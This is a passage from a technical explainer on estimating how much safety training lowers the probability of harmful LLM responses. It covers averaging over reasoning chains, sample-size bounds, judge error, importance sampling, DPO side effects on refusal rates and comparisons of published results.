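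The probability we want is that of the answer after whatever reasoning the model might write. With z for the reasoning, it is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\pi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

There are too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over, so the measurer samples some. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which uses the same kind of average to choose better answers, describes a practical way to do this. For each sample, the model writes until it produces the marker that closes the reasoning. The measurer stops it there and computes the probability of the answer y after that chain. The mean of these probabilities estimates P(y | x).

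It is important to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that averaging the log-probabilities gives too low a result. In a safety measurement, this error can greatly exaggerate the reduction. Suppose a harmful answer has a log-probability of −40 after reasoning that decides to comply and −100 after reasoning that decides to refuse, both before and after safety training. Training only makes compliant reasoning rarer, from one chain in 4 to one in 1,000. The natural log of the average probability then falls by about 5.5, but the average log-probability falls by about 15.

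| Method | Before | After | Drop | The probability appears to fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then take the log | −41.4 | −46.9 | 5.5 | 250 |
| Average the log-probabilities | −85.0 | −99.9 | 14.9 | 3 million |

The true reduction is 250-fold. Averaging the logs gives a three-million-fold reduction because the average reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is after a refusing chain, and that barely affects how often the answer appears.

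Even with correct averaging, the estimate is inaccurate if there are too few samples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 32 sampled chains for their more precise estimates, and they note that any such estimate of the log-probability is too low on average. In the example, 32 chains from the comparison model will almost certainly include several compliant ones, so the estimate will be close to −41.4. But 32 chains from the safety-trained model have a 97% chance of including none. The estimate for that model is then −100, and the measured drop is about 59 nats, or 25 orders of magnitude. The bias doesn't cancel between the two models, because safety training made compliant chains rare.

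Each model also has to write its own reasoning, because scoring the answer after the same fixed chains leaves out any change in how the models reason. In the example, the answer's log-probability after a compliant chain is −40 under both models, so the measured drop would be zero. The result would also be misleading for Ma and colleagues' models, because training mainly changed what comes before the reply.

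A useful check is to have a judge count the sampled chains that end in a decision to comply, and to report that share along with how much safety training lowers the answer's likelihood after compliant chains alone. Here the share of compliant chains falls from 25% to 0.1% and the answer's likelihood after them doesn't change, so the whole reduction comes from fewer chains ending in a decision to comply. But measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of chains, and each may be far longer than the answer. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their importance sampling to the reasoning and the answer together, with the judge reading only the answer, but they have so far tested the method only on models that answer directly.

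## Estimating the probability of any harmful response by sampling

To estimate harmful mass, the total probability of all harmful responses to a prompt, measurers sample responses and count the harmful ones. For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Fix the exact prompt string, including the chat template and any system prompt.
2. Fix the decoding settings. Temperature 1 with no tokens excluded matches the log-probabilities from scoring. If users get other settings, those give a more relevant rate.
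3. Fix a maximum length that leaves room for a full answer. A 50-token limit could cut a response off during its opening disclaimer, before any harmful content.
4. Draw n responses independently.
5. Have the judge label each one, and divide the number of harmful responses by n.
6. Compute a confidence interval.

Both models need the same settings, length limit and judge.

### How many samples a rate needs

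When harmful responses are rare, the precision of the estimate depends on how many of them the sample contains. With k harmful responses, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, so the relative error is about 32% with 10 harmful responses and 10% with 100. Getting 100 takes about 1,000 samples if the probability of a harmful response is 0.1, and about a million if it is 10⁻⁴.

Angell and colleagues give an example. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the estimate is 10⁻³ and the 95% interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (The paper prints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the estimate itself.)

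Scholten and colleagues recommend reporting an upper bound, which they compute with the Clopper–Pearson method. It needs no assumptions about what the model's outputs look like. If none of the n responses is harmful, the bound is easy to derive. A model with harmful mass H gives n harmless responses in a row with probability (1 − H)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of H at which this probability is 5%:

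$$H_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples, none harmful | 95% upper bound on harmful mass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

An observed rate of 0% is therefore no evidence of an infinite reduction. Suppose the comparison model gives 300 harmful responses in 1,000 samples and the safety-trained model gives none in 1,000. With 97.5% confidence for each bound, the comparison model's probability of a harmful response is at least 27.2% and the safety-trained model's is at most 0.37%, so the data support a reduction of at least 74-fold. If the safety-trained model gave no harmful responses in 10,000 samples, the minimum reduction would be about 740-fold. Taking more samples from the comparison model would hardly change that minimum.

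Some judges grade responses on a scale instead of labelling them harmful or harmless. For these judges, Scholten and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability that a response scores above a threshold. This bound holds for every threshold at once, but it is much looser than the yes-or-no bound. If none of 1,024 sampled responses scores above the threshold, the two bounds are 3.8% and 0.29%. When harmful responses are rare, it is better to choose one threshold before sampling and use the yes-or-no bound.

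### Errors by the judge

These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. If the judge catches a share s of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the rate it reports is, on average,

$$r=sH+f(1-H)$$

Take a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and a safety-trained model that cuts harmful mass from 0.3 to 10⁻⁴:

| | True harmful mass | Rate the judge reports |
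|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 30% | 27.7% |
| Safety-trained model | 0.01% | 1.009% |
| A model that never responds harmfully | 0% | 1.000% |

The true reduction is 3,000-fold, but the measured reduction is only 27-fold. More samples won't help, because the interval just narrows around 1.009%. In principle we could solve the equation for H, but when H is 10⁻⁴ and the judge's false positive rate f is 1%, we would need to know f to within about 0.001 percentage points. Estimating f that precisely would take around 100 million harmless responses with known labels.

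People can remove the judge's false alarms by reading every response it flags. In 10,000 samples from the safety-trained model, that would be about 101 responses, of which about one is really harmful. This doesn't recover the harmful responses that the judge missed.

The harmful responses a judge misses matter less when measuring a reduction, because they cancel if the judge misses the same share for both models. But a safety-trained model may surround its harmful answers with warnings that mislead the judge. If the judge catches 90% of the comparison model's harmful responses and only 45% of the safety-trained model's, the reduction will look twice as large as it is. Reading a random set of unflagged responses can reveal this problem if harmful responses are common, but if they are rare, the set will probably contain none.

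### Ten thousand samples per prompt

Angell and colleagues tested five models, drawing 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful queries. A small model fine-tuned for the StrongREJECT benchmark gave each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
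|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

It would be easy to read the last column as saying that Llama-3.1-8B responds harmfully 74% of the time. In fact a query counts if even one response in 10,000 was harmful. A query with harmful mass H enters the column with probability

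$$1-(1-H)^{10{,}000}$$

which is 63% for a harmful mass of 10⁻⁴ and over 99.99% for 10⁻³. The column can't distinguish a harmful mass of 10⁻³ from one of 0.5.

It can even rank models in the wrong order. A model with a harmful mass of 0.0005 on every query would score 99% in the last column, while a model with 0.5 on a tenth of the queries and zero on the rest would score 10%. But users who ask each query once would get harmful responses 0.05% of the time from the first model and 5% from the second.

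For the same reason, these shares are a poor measure of what safety training achieves. If training cut the probability of a harmful response to each query from 0.1 to 0.001, the models before and after training would both score almost 100%, hiding a hundredfold reduction. All five models in the experiment had already had safety training, so the table can't show how much that training reduced harmful responses.

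The share of queries with a harmful response also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer such queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 samples per query. This is probably because Qwen has more queries where a harmful response is fairly likely, while Llama has more where one is unlikely but possible.

False alarms are a particular danger when one flagged response is enough to count a query as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would make 63% of queries count as harmful, even for a model that always refused. Angell and colleagues name judge error as a limitation but give no rate for it. Their results suggest an upper limit on that rate, since 82.1% of queries to Olmo-3-7B had no flagged response. If false alarms were equally likely on every query, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's harmless responses.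 A rate that low couldn't produce Llama's 74%. But the judge may misread Llama's style of refusal more often, and the paper reports no check by human readers.

The gap between the two columns supports Scholten and colleagues' argument that greedy decoding can falsely suggest successful alignment. Greedy decoding can also make a model look less safe than it is. If a model opens with a compliant word 20% of the time and splits the other 80% evenly among ten refusal openings, the compliant word is the most probable opening. Greedy decoding would then produce a harmful answer every time, although four out of five users would get a refusal under sampling.

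### Importance sampling

Direct sampling from a safe model spends almost all its effort on refusals. With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues instead draw responses from a modified copy of the tested model that answers harmfully more often, called the proposal, and correct for the difference afterwards. Each harmful response gets a weight, which is its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless responses count as zero, and the estimate is the average:

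$$\hat H(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x)$$

Here π is the tested model, q is the proposal, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Computing the importance weights requires summing token log-probabilities from both models. The sums must include the end-of-text token because the estimate concerns complete responses. Angell and colleagues' way of building the proposal also requires the tested model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply their method to a closed model.

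The estimate is unbiased because the proposal's probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right]=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}\pi(y\mid x)=H(x)$$

The proposal must be able to generate every harmful response that the tested model can generate, or the sum will leave some out. The earlier method, which averages probability ratios over the comparison model's harmful samples, relies on the same cancellation.

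Unbiased only means that the estimates are right on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be far off if the weights are very uneven. Here is an invented prompt with two harmful responses and a true harmful mass of 10⁻⁴:

| Harmful response | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.499 | 0.00004 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

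The proposal produces a harmful response half the time, but it rarely produces B, the tested model's more likely harmful response. In 61% of runs with 500 samples, B never appears, and the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value. The standard error computed from those samples is only about 4% of the estimate, so the estimate looks reliable. In another 30% of runs, B appears once, and the estimate is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly twice the true value.

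A proposal that wrote A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4 would keep them in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would be 0.0002, and 500 samples would estimate the harmful mass to within about 4%. Direct sampling would need about 5 million samples for the same precision. The ideal proposal writes only harmful responses, in exactly the tested model's proportions. Its weights all equal the harmful mass, so one sample would be enough, but nobody can sample from it in practice.

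It is hard to keep the weights even when responses are long, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the proposal produces a harmful response half the time, the true probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁴, and the log weights of the harmful responses are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 1 nat, importance sampling needs about 2,250 times fewer samples than direct sampling. At 2 nats, it needs about 90 times fewer. At 3 nats, which is a small spread for a sum of several hundred log ratios, it needs more samples than direct sampling.

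A proposal that complies more readily yields more harmful samples but also tends to differ more from the tested model, so it isn't always better. Angell and colleagues tuned their modified copies on 10% of the queries to keep the variance low, and used one copy per tested model for all queries. The tuned copy had a smaller error than the several untuned versions they compared it with, for every model.

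### How well the estimates agree with direct sampling

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches direct estimates from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They compared estimates from 1,000 importance samples and 10,000 direct samples on the 313 harmful queries, and the two were close for most queries. They also found a nonzero harmful mass on more queries with 500 importance samples than with 1,000 direct samples.

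The results were similar for estimates of how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or made up facts in response to 20 leading but harmless questions per behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was biggest where the behaviour was rarest.

The agreement is good evidence when the harmful mass is about 10⁻³ or higher, because 10,000 direct samples then contain an average of ten or more harmful responses. At 10⁻⁴ they contain an average of one, so the direct estimate is very noisy. The claim that 500 samples can estimate a harmful mass of around 10⁻⁴ may well be true on average over many queries, but this comparison can't confirm it for any one query.

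Direct sampling provides almost no check on importance-sampling estimates below 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues left out every query for which direct sampling found no harmful response, which excluded 26% of queries for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The exclusion also distorts the comparison near the cut-off. If a query's true probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁵, it has about a 10% chance of producing one in 10,000 samples. When it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high, and an accurate importance-sampling estimate will appear too low.

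The unchecked estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² in the experiment with reworded queries might be correct, or the proposal might have missed the responses that account for most of the probability of a harmful response, as in the example with response B.

An estimate of exactly zero, which Angell and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B, is even harder to interpret. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to it, because the samples come from the proposal rather than the tested model. If 1,000 samples contain nothing harmful, the rule only gives an upper bound on how often the proposal answers harmfully.

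When measuring how much safety training reduces harmful responses, direct sampling is usually enough for the comparison model, and importance sampling is worth the extra effort for the safety-trained one. There are two easy ways to check the importance-sampling estimate. One is to run both methods on prompts where harmful responses are common enough to count. The other is to repeat the estimate with a second proposal distribution, built differently. If the two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one proposal is undersampling some harmful responses.

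### A fixed output as a cheap proxy

For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues scored one fixed harmful sentence for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, rather than sampling responses. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance.

If every response that begins with the sentence counts as harmful, the sentence's probability is a lower bound on the harmful mass. This bound may be many orders of magnitude too low, because it leaves out harmful responses that begin differently. The ratio of the bounds before and after training does not bound the reduction in harmful mass, because training may change the sentence's probability by a different factor (see the identity for single texts).

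They aimed to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries by testing only 100 to 1,000. They transformed each probability p into −log(−log p), fitted a straight line to the ten highest values against the logarithm of how rare such values are, and extended the line to rarer queries. The forecasts missed the true maximum by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures for the main method cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

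These errors are the differences between the fixed sentence's forecast and true probabilities, so they don't show how closely that sentence's probability follows the probability of any harmful response.

To get closer to real behaviour, Jones and colleagues also tested repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each of 10,000 queries, they drew 100 responses (500 for substances where harmful responses were rarest), and they counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The average absolute error in forecasting the highest rate was 0.172 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5) according to the main text, but 0.12 according to the appendix. Using the highest rate in the small test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, so extending the line made the forecasts more accurate.

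The improvement from 1.7 to 0.17 is probably due in large part to the size of the probabilities. With 100 responses per query, the lowest nonzero rate is 1%, and a maximum between 1% and 100% leaves little room for errors of several orders of magnitude. Checking for the keyword is also a crude way to identify harmful responses, since a warning or a refusal can contain it too.

### Risk for one prompt and risk across prompts

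Everything so far concerns the harmful mass H(x) of a single prompt x. The rate of harmful responses that users see is its average over the prompts they send:

$$\bar H=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,[H(x)]$$

where 𝒟 is the distribution of prompts. An average of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, or that one prompt in a million always gets one. Someone who resamples a single prompt many times could eventually find harm in the first case, but would almost certainly find none in the second.

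The two risks call for different ways of dividing the same number of samples among prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts have a harmful mass of 0.5 and the rest have zero, so the average is 0.5%. Sampling one response to each of 10,000 prompts will produce about 50 harmful responses. Sampling 100 responses to each of 100 prompts also gives 10,000 samples, but there is a 37% chance that none of those prompts is a risky one. The measurer would then see no harmful responses, and applying the 3/n rule to 10,000 samples would give an upper bound of 0.03%, 17 times lower than the true rate. The rule requires independent trials, but responses to the same prompt share that prompt's risk. With several responses per prompt, the interval has to be calculated from the variation between prompts.

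An average can also look reassuring when the number of queries is large. Jones and colleagues calculate an aggregate risk, the probability of at least one harmful response when each of n queries gets one reply:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-H(x_i)\big)$$

The probability of at least one harmful response across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a thousand queries has a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one is 63%.

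Angell and colleagues instead forecast the worst query. If a share F of queries has a harmful mass below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries reaches it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their reworded queries, and the formula predicted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, though. They describe splitting the reworded queries at random, and with 25 per request, nearly every request would have had some in both parts. The other 70% were therefore mostly new wordings of requests already used to estimate F.

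Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the target as the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice. Under greedy decoding, each prompt either triggers that token or doesn't, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. They note that a direct estimate from n sampled prompts is almost always zero when the probability is far below 1/n, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling over prompts will probably also give an estimate of zero if the search finds no prompt that triggers the token.

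Wu and Hilton built a benchmark from three tiny models with one, two and four layers. They obtained reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ from about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and prompt distribution, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. But many estimates were zero, for which their error measure is undefined, so they first adjusted each method's outputs using the reference probabilities, which are not available when measuring a real model.

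*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used this benchmark again, with an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling over prompts often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. One of the extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method, which moves towards the rare event in steps, was less biased but varied more from token to token.

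The best method depended on how heavily the error measure penalized underestimates. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by only 1.4. Under penalties like these, the method that overestimates scored best. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. The rarest cases are uncertain because a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ is based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion prompts.

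It's unclear whether these rankings carry over to harmful responses from large models, where the event is a whole response and the output is random. The direction of the error still matters, because underestimating the safety-trained model's probability of a harmful response exaggerates the reduction, as does overestimating the comparison model's. A cautious estimate of the reduction is a lower bound on the comparison model's probability divided by an upper bound on the safety-trained model's.

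Researchers can estimate rare risks across prompts without access to a model's token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) does this by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth and 20% of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations.

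Eshra and colleagues applied the method to overlong and repetitive responses, whose severity rises smoothly. A harmfulness judge with five possible scores gives far fewer steps, and if most responses are flat refusals that score zero, the first round has no useful differences in score to select on. The prompts are also artificial, because another model's token embeddings determine which ones are likely. The estimates changed substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues present them as a common reference for comparing models and do not claim to measure how often real users would see the behaviour.

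## Checking a likelihood result against the model's behaviour

A lower likelihood for a harmful text doesn't show whether the lost probability went to refusals or to other harmful answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that under DPO, the lost probability may go to responses outside the training pair, especially those that were already likely, as in the squeezing effect. Finding out where it went requires sampling responses from the model.

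Razin and colleagues ran an experiment small enough to track most of the probability. They asked OLMo-1B whether it would say a given statement, such as that the ends justify the means, and trained it with DPO on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". In the eight runs they kept, the loss fell at every step, so the gap between the two answers kept widening. But after 5 steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40, and after 25 steps the largest increase was in lower-case "no", up by 0.90. The loss did not show that the model had moved towards agreeing with the statement and then back.

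### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The fall in refusal rates mentioned earlier comes from the same paper's main experiment. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and used 85% of them to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge labelled each one a refusal or a non-refusal. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. They then trained each model with DPO for one epoch, with beta set to 0.1. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

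On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the held-out prompts. Non-refusals became 2.3 times as common for Gemma and 2.6 times as common for Llama. When prompted for an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two refusals before training that differed by only a few words, but wrote the email after training.

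Razin and colleagues attribute the problem to this similarity, since lowering the likelihood of a rejected response also lowers the likelihood of a chosen response that is nearly the same. They also tried three remedies. The table gives the mean change in the log-probability of the chosen responses, in nats, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
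|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on self-sampled pairs | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 | Fell |
| The same, plus a term that rewards likely chosen responses | +20.2 ± 2.4 | +28.6 ± 0.3 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 | Rose |
| DPO on "gold" pairs | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 | Did not fall |

Each gold pair contains one refusal and one non-refusal, written by various other models and labelled by people. The comparison with the first row doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the gold runs also used a learning rate five times lower.

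Someone who watched only the loss during the first run would have seen it fall and concluded that the training was working. The drop in the rejected responses' likelihood would have looked even more convincing. The paper doesn't tabulate that drop, but the loss gives a lower bound on its average. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 (the natural log of 2), when every gap is zero. Because the loss is a convex function of the gap, an average loss below 0.69 means that the average gap is positive, so the rejected responses lost more than the chosen ones. The chosen ones lost 59.2 nats for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Someone could therefore have reported that the rejected responses had become over 10²⁵ times less likely for Gemma and over 10²⁰ times less likely for Llama, while both models were refusing far less often.

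Relying on the log-likelihood of the chosen refusals would have given a correct warning in the first row and a false alarm in the third, where it fell by 46 and 28 nats although the models refused more. This is less surprising given the KL identity, because the chosen responses were sampled from the original model. The filtered models probably refused in different words.

This experiment is limited evidence about scoring harmful text, because most of the rejected responses whose likelihood fell were themselves refusals. Filtering the rejected responses for harm first would have removed most of them. But refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, and the chosen responses again became less likely. By the same argument from the loss, the rejected responses in those pairs very probably became less likely too. The paper gives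 no figures for these runs, and it doesn't claim that such failures happen in every setting.

### A first-token score that followed behaviour

A cheap score can sometimes follow behaviour closely. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, wanted to find the examples in a fine-tuning dataset that would damage a model's safety. For this they needed a measure of safety that they could differentiate, which rules out counting sampled responses. They used the model's logits, the numbers that go into the softmax, at the first token of its response to a harmful prompt:

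$$s(x)=\text{logit}(\text{"I"})-\text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})=\log\frac{\pi(\text{"I"}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{"Sure"}\mid x)}$$

The two expressions are equal because the softmax total cancels. If the score falls by 6.9, "I", the usual opening of a refusal, has become about 1,000 times less likely relative to "Sure".

To check the score, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmful or harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most probable first token on every harmful prompt for the two Llama models and on about 85% for Qwen. Harmful fine-tuning made "Sure" the most probable first token within 10 to 15 steps for Llama-3.1 and Qwen, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2. In all three models, the score began to fall when the share of non-refusals began to rise.

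They call the two "well correlated" but give no correlation coefficient. The 0.92 elsewhere in the paper measures how well the harmfulness ratings of training examples from one test prompt agree with the average ratings from nine others. A coefficient from these runs might not have meant much, since any two quantities that each move steadily in one direction over 25 steps will correlate. Better evidence comes from a test with single training examples, in which the score fell sharply after a harmful example and stayed fairly stable after a harmless one.

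The filter's success indirectly supports the score. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful answers, and the share of 100 AdvBench questions it did not refuse rose from 4% to 98%. When they removed the examples whose training gradients would most reduce the score before fine-tuning, the share was 1%.

Unlike the training loss in Razin and colleagues' experiment, this score compares refusing with complying, at the point where these models usually start to do one or the other. It also uses prompts from outside the fine-tuning data. But the evidence comes from training that destroys safety, and the score might follow behaviour less closely when training slightly improves the safety of a model that already refuses. The score also depends on how a model opens its answers. Hu and colleagues tried harmful examples that all began with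 "I can help with this." and report that the model still moved towards "Sure", but they give no logits for this test. For a reasoning model, the first output token comes long before the model refuses or complies.

A score based on more tokens depends less on any one opening. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares the logits of a list of refusal words with those of a list of compliance words. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five versions of the lists all separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of at least 0.964. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores as more compliant than a randomly chosen failure.) But the test covered only 60 cases, few of them successful attacks, and the paper calls it a sanity check.

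A refusal score can also rise sharply without producing refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared one aligned model's scores on 658 prompts with its scores on rewritten versions, using only prompts whose rewritten version drew no detected refusal. The log-probability of "I can't fulfill that request." was 16.1 nats higher after the rewritten prompts, which makes the sentence ten million times more likely. Its log-probability was still only −8.4, or a probability of about 1 in 4,300. *Safety Offset Learning* also cautions that "I" isn't specific to refusals, and the same caution applies to the GradShield score.

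### Non-refusals are not always harmful

A behavioural check that counts only refusals can miss safe responses that don't explicitly refuse. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) labelled 91,090 responses to harmful prompts, once for explicit refusal and once for safety with the classifier Llama Guard. The labels disagreed on 9,653 responses (the paper prints 9.653). In 92% of these disagreements, Llama Guard rated the response safe although it contained no recognized refusal.

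The harmfulness rate and the compliance rate can move in opposite directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked both in Llama models during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. For the one-billion-parameter model, the harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose overall. The paper suggests that the judges make errors because small models' answers are less coherent.

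Llama's refusals fell by 41 points in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but harmful responses may have risen by less. Some of the new non-refusals may have been harmless, although the pyramid-scheme email was clearly harmful.

### A joint check

Scoring several kinds of text together shows more than scoring one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) did this after a single DPO step on one pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. Unrelated responses barely changed, but responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. For safety training, a short version of such a test could go as follows:

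1. Choose about 300 harmful prompts that neither model saw in training.
2. For each prompt, collect a harmful answer, a refusal and a harmless answer. If the prompt asks for a phishing email, the harmless answer might explain how to recognize one.
3. Score all three under both models, with the same prompt format, and calculate the mean drop for each kind.
4. Sample one response per prompt from each model, at temperature 1.
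5. Have a judge label each response as a refusal, a harmful answer, a harmless answer or nonsense, and read some of them yourself.

It helps to collect refusals from both models. The argument about the total probability of harmful responses also applies to refusals, so the average change on the comparison model's refusals understates any rise in the total probability of refusals, while the average change on the trained model's refusals overstates it. Using only the comparison model's refusals could repeat the false alarm in the third row of Razin and colleagues' results.

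A sample of 300 responses measures a rate near 50% to within about 6 percentage points, which is easily enough to detect falls of 26 and 41 points. But even if none of the 300 responses is harmful, the sample can't rule out a harmful-response rate of 1%, according to the 3/n rule.

| Scores after training | Sampled responses | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts fall, refusals rise | Fewer harmful, more refusals | Probability moved from harmful answers to refusals |
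| Harmful texts fall | As many harmful as before, or more | Probability moved to harmful answers that nobody scored |
| All three kinds fall by similar amounts | Little change | Training narrowed or restyled the output in general |
| Harmful texts barely change | Fewer harmful | The scored texts are unlike what either model writes, or the scoring format is wrong |
| Harmful texts and refusals fall, harmless answers rise | Fewer harmful, fewer refusals | The model now gives safe answers instead of refusing |
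| Refusals rise steeply | No more refusals than before | Refusals started out so unlikely that they are still rare |
| Harmful texts fall | None harmful from either model | The prompts are too easy, or the sample is too small, to test the score |

The third pattern appears in Mouiche's Pythia results, where irrelevant texts lost as much probability as the rejected responses. Harmful responses can also become rarer because training has broken the model, so the share of nonsensical responses needs checking too. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* accounts for this by counting a refusal as coherent only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50.

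If the likelihood of the harmful texts falls but the sampled responses are no safer, the trained model's harmful responses can be scored under the models from before and after training. If these responses have become more likely, training has moved probability towards them, and they belong in the scored set. If they have also become less likely, the next things to check are the judge and any difference between the prompts used for scoring and for sampling.

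## Why published reductions differ by orders of magnitude

Readers who have measured a reduction will usually want to compare it with published ones, but papers seldom measure the same thing. For example, *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful questions and counted how often they still gave harmful answers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of DPO that gives the rejected response slightly less weight in the loss, so that the chosen response loses less probability.

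| Source and model | Quantity | Texts | Unit | Comparison model | Prompts | Stated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouiche, Pythia-410M | Log-likelihood drop | Rejected responses, many of them harmless | Nats, summed | Fine-tuned model before DPO | Dialogues with "Human" and "Assistant" labels | 26.35 |
| Mouiche, LLaMA-7B | Log-likelihood drop | Same kind | Nats, summed | Fine-tuned model before DPO | Same kind | 0.88 |
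| Yang and colleagues | Perplexity | Held-out chosen responses | Perplexity | Same model trained with DPO-Shift | General requests | 4.475 with DPO-Shift, 18.996 with DPO |
| Qi and colleagues, Gemma-7B | Share of harmful responses | The model's own | Percent | Pretrained base model | Direct harmful instructions | 85.4% to 2.1% |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B | Share of unsafe responses | The model's own | Percent | Model after supervised fine-tuning | HarmBench requests | 9.5% to 4.0% |
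| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Share of harmful responses | The model's own | Percentage points, printed as "%" | Reasoning model before safety training | BeaverTails questions | "59.6%" |
| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 Thinking | Share of unsafe responses | The model's own | Percent | o3 | ChatGPT users' prompts | 15% to 10% |
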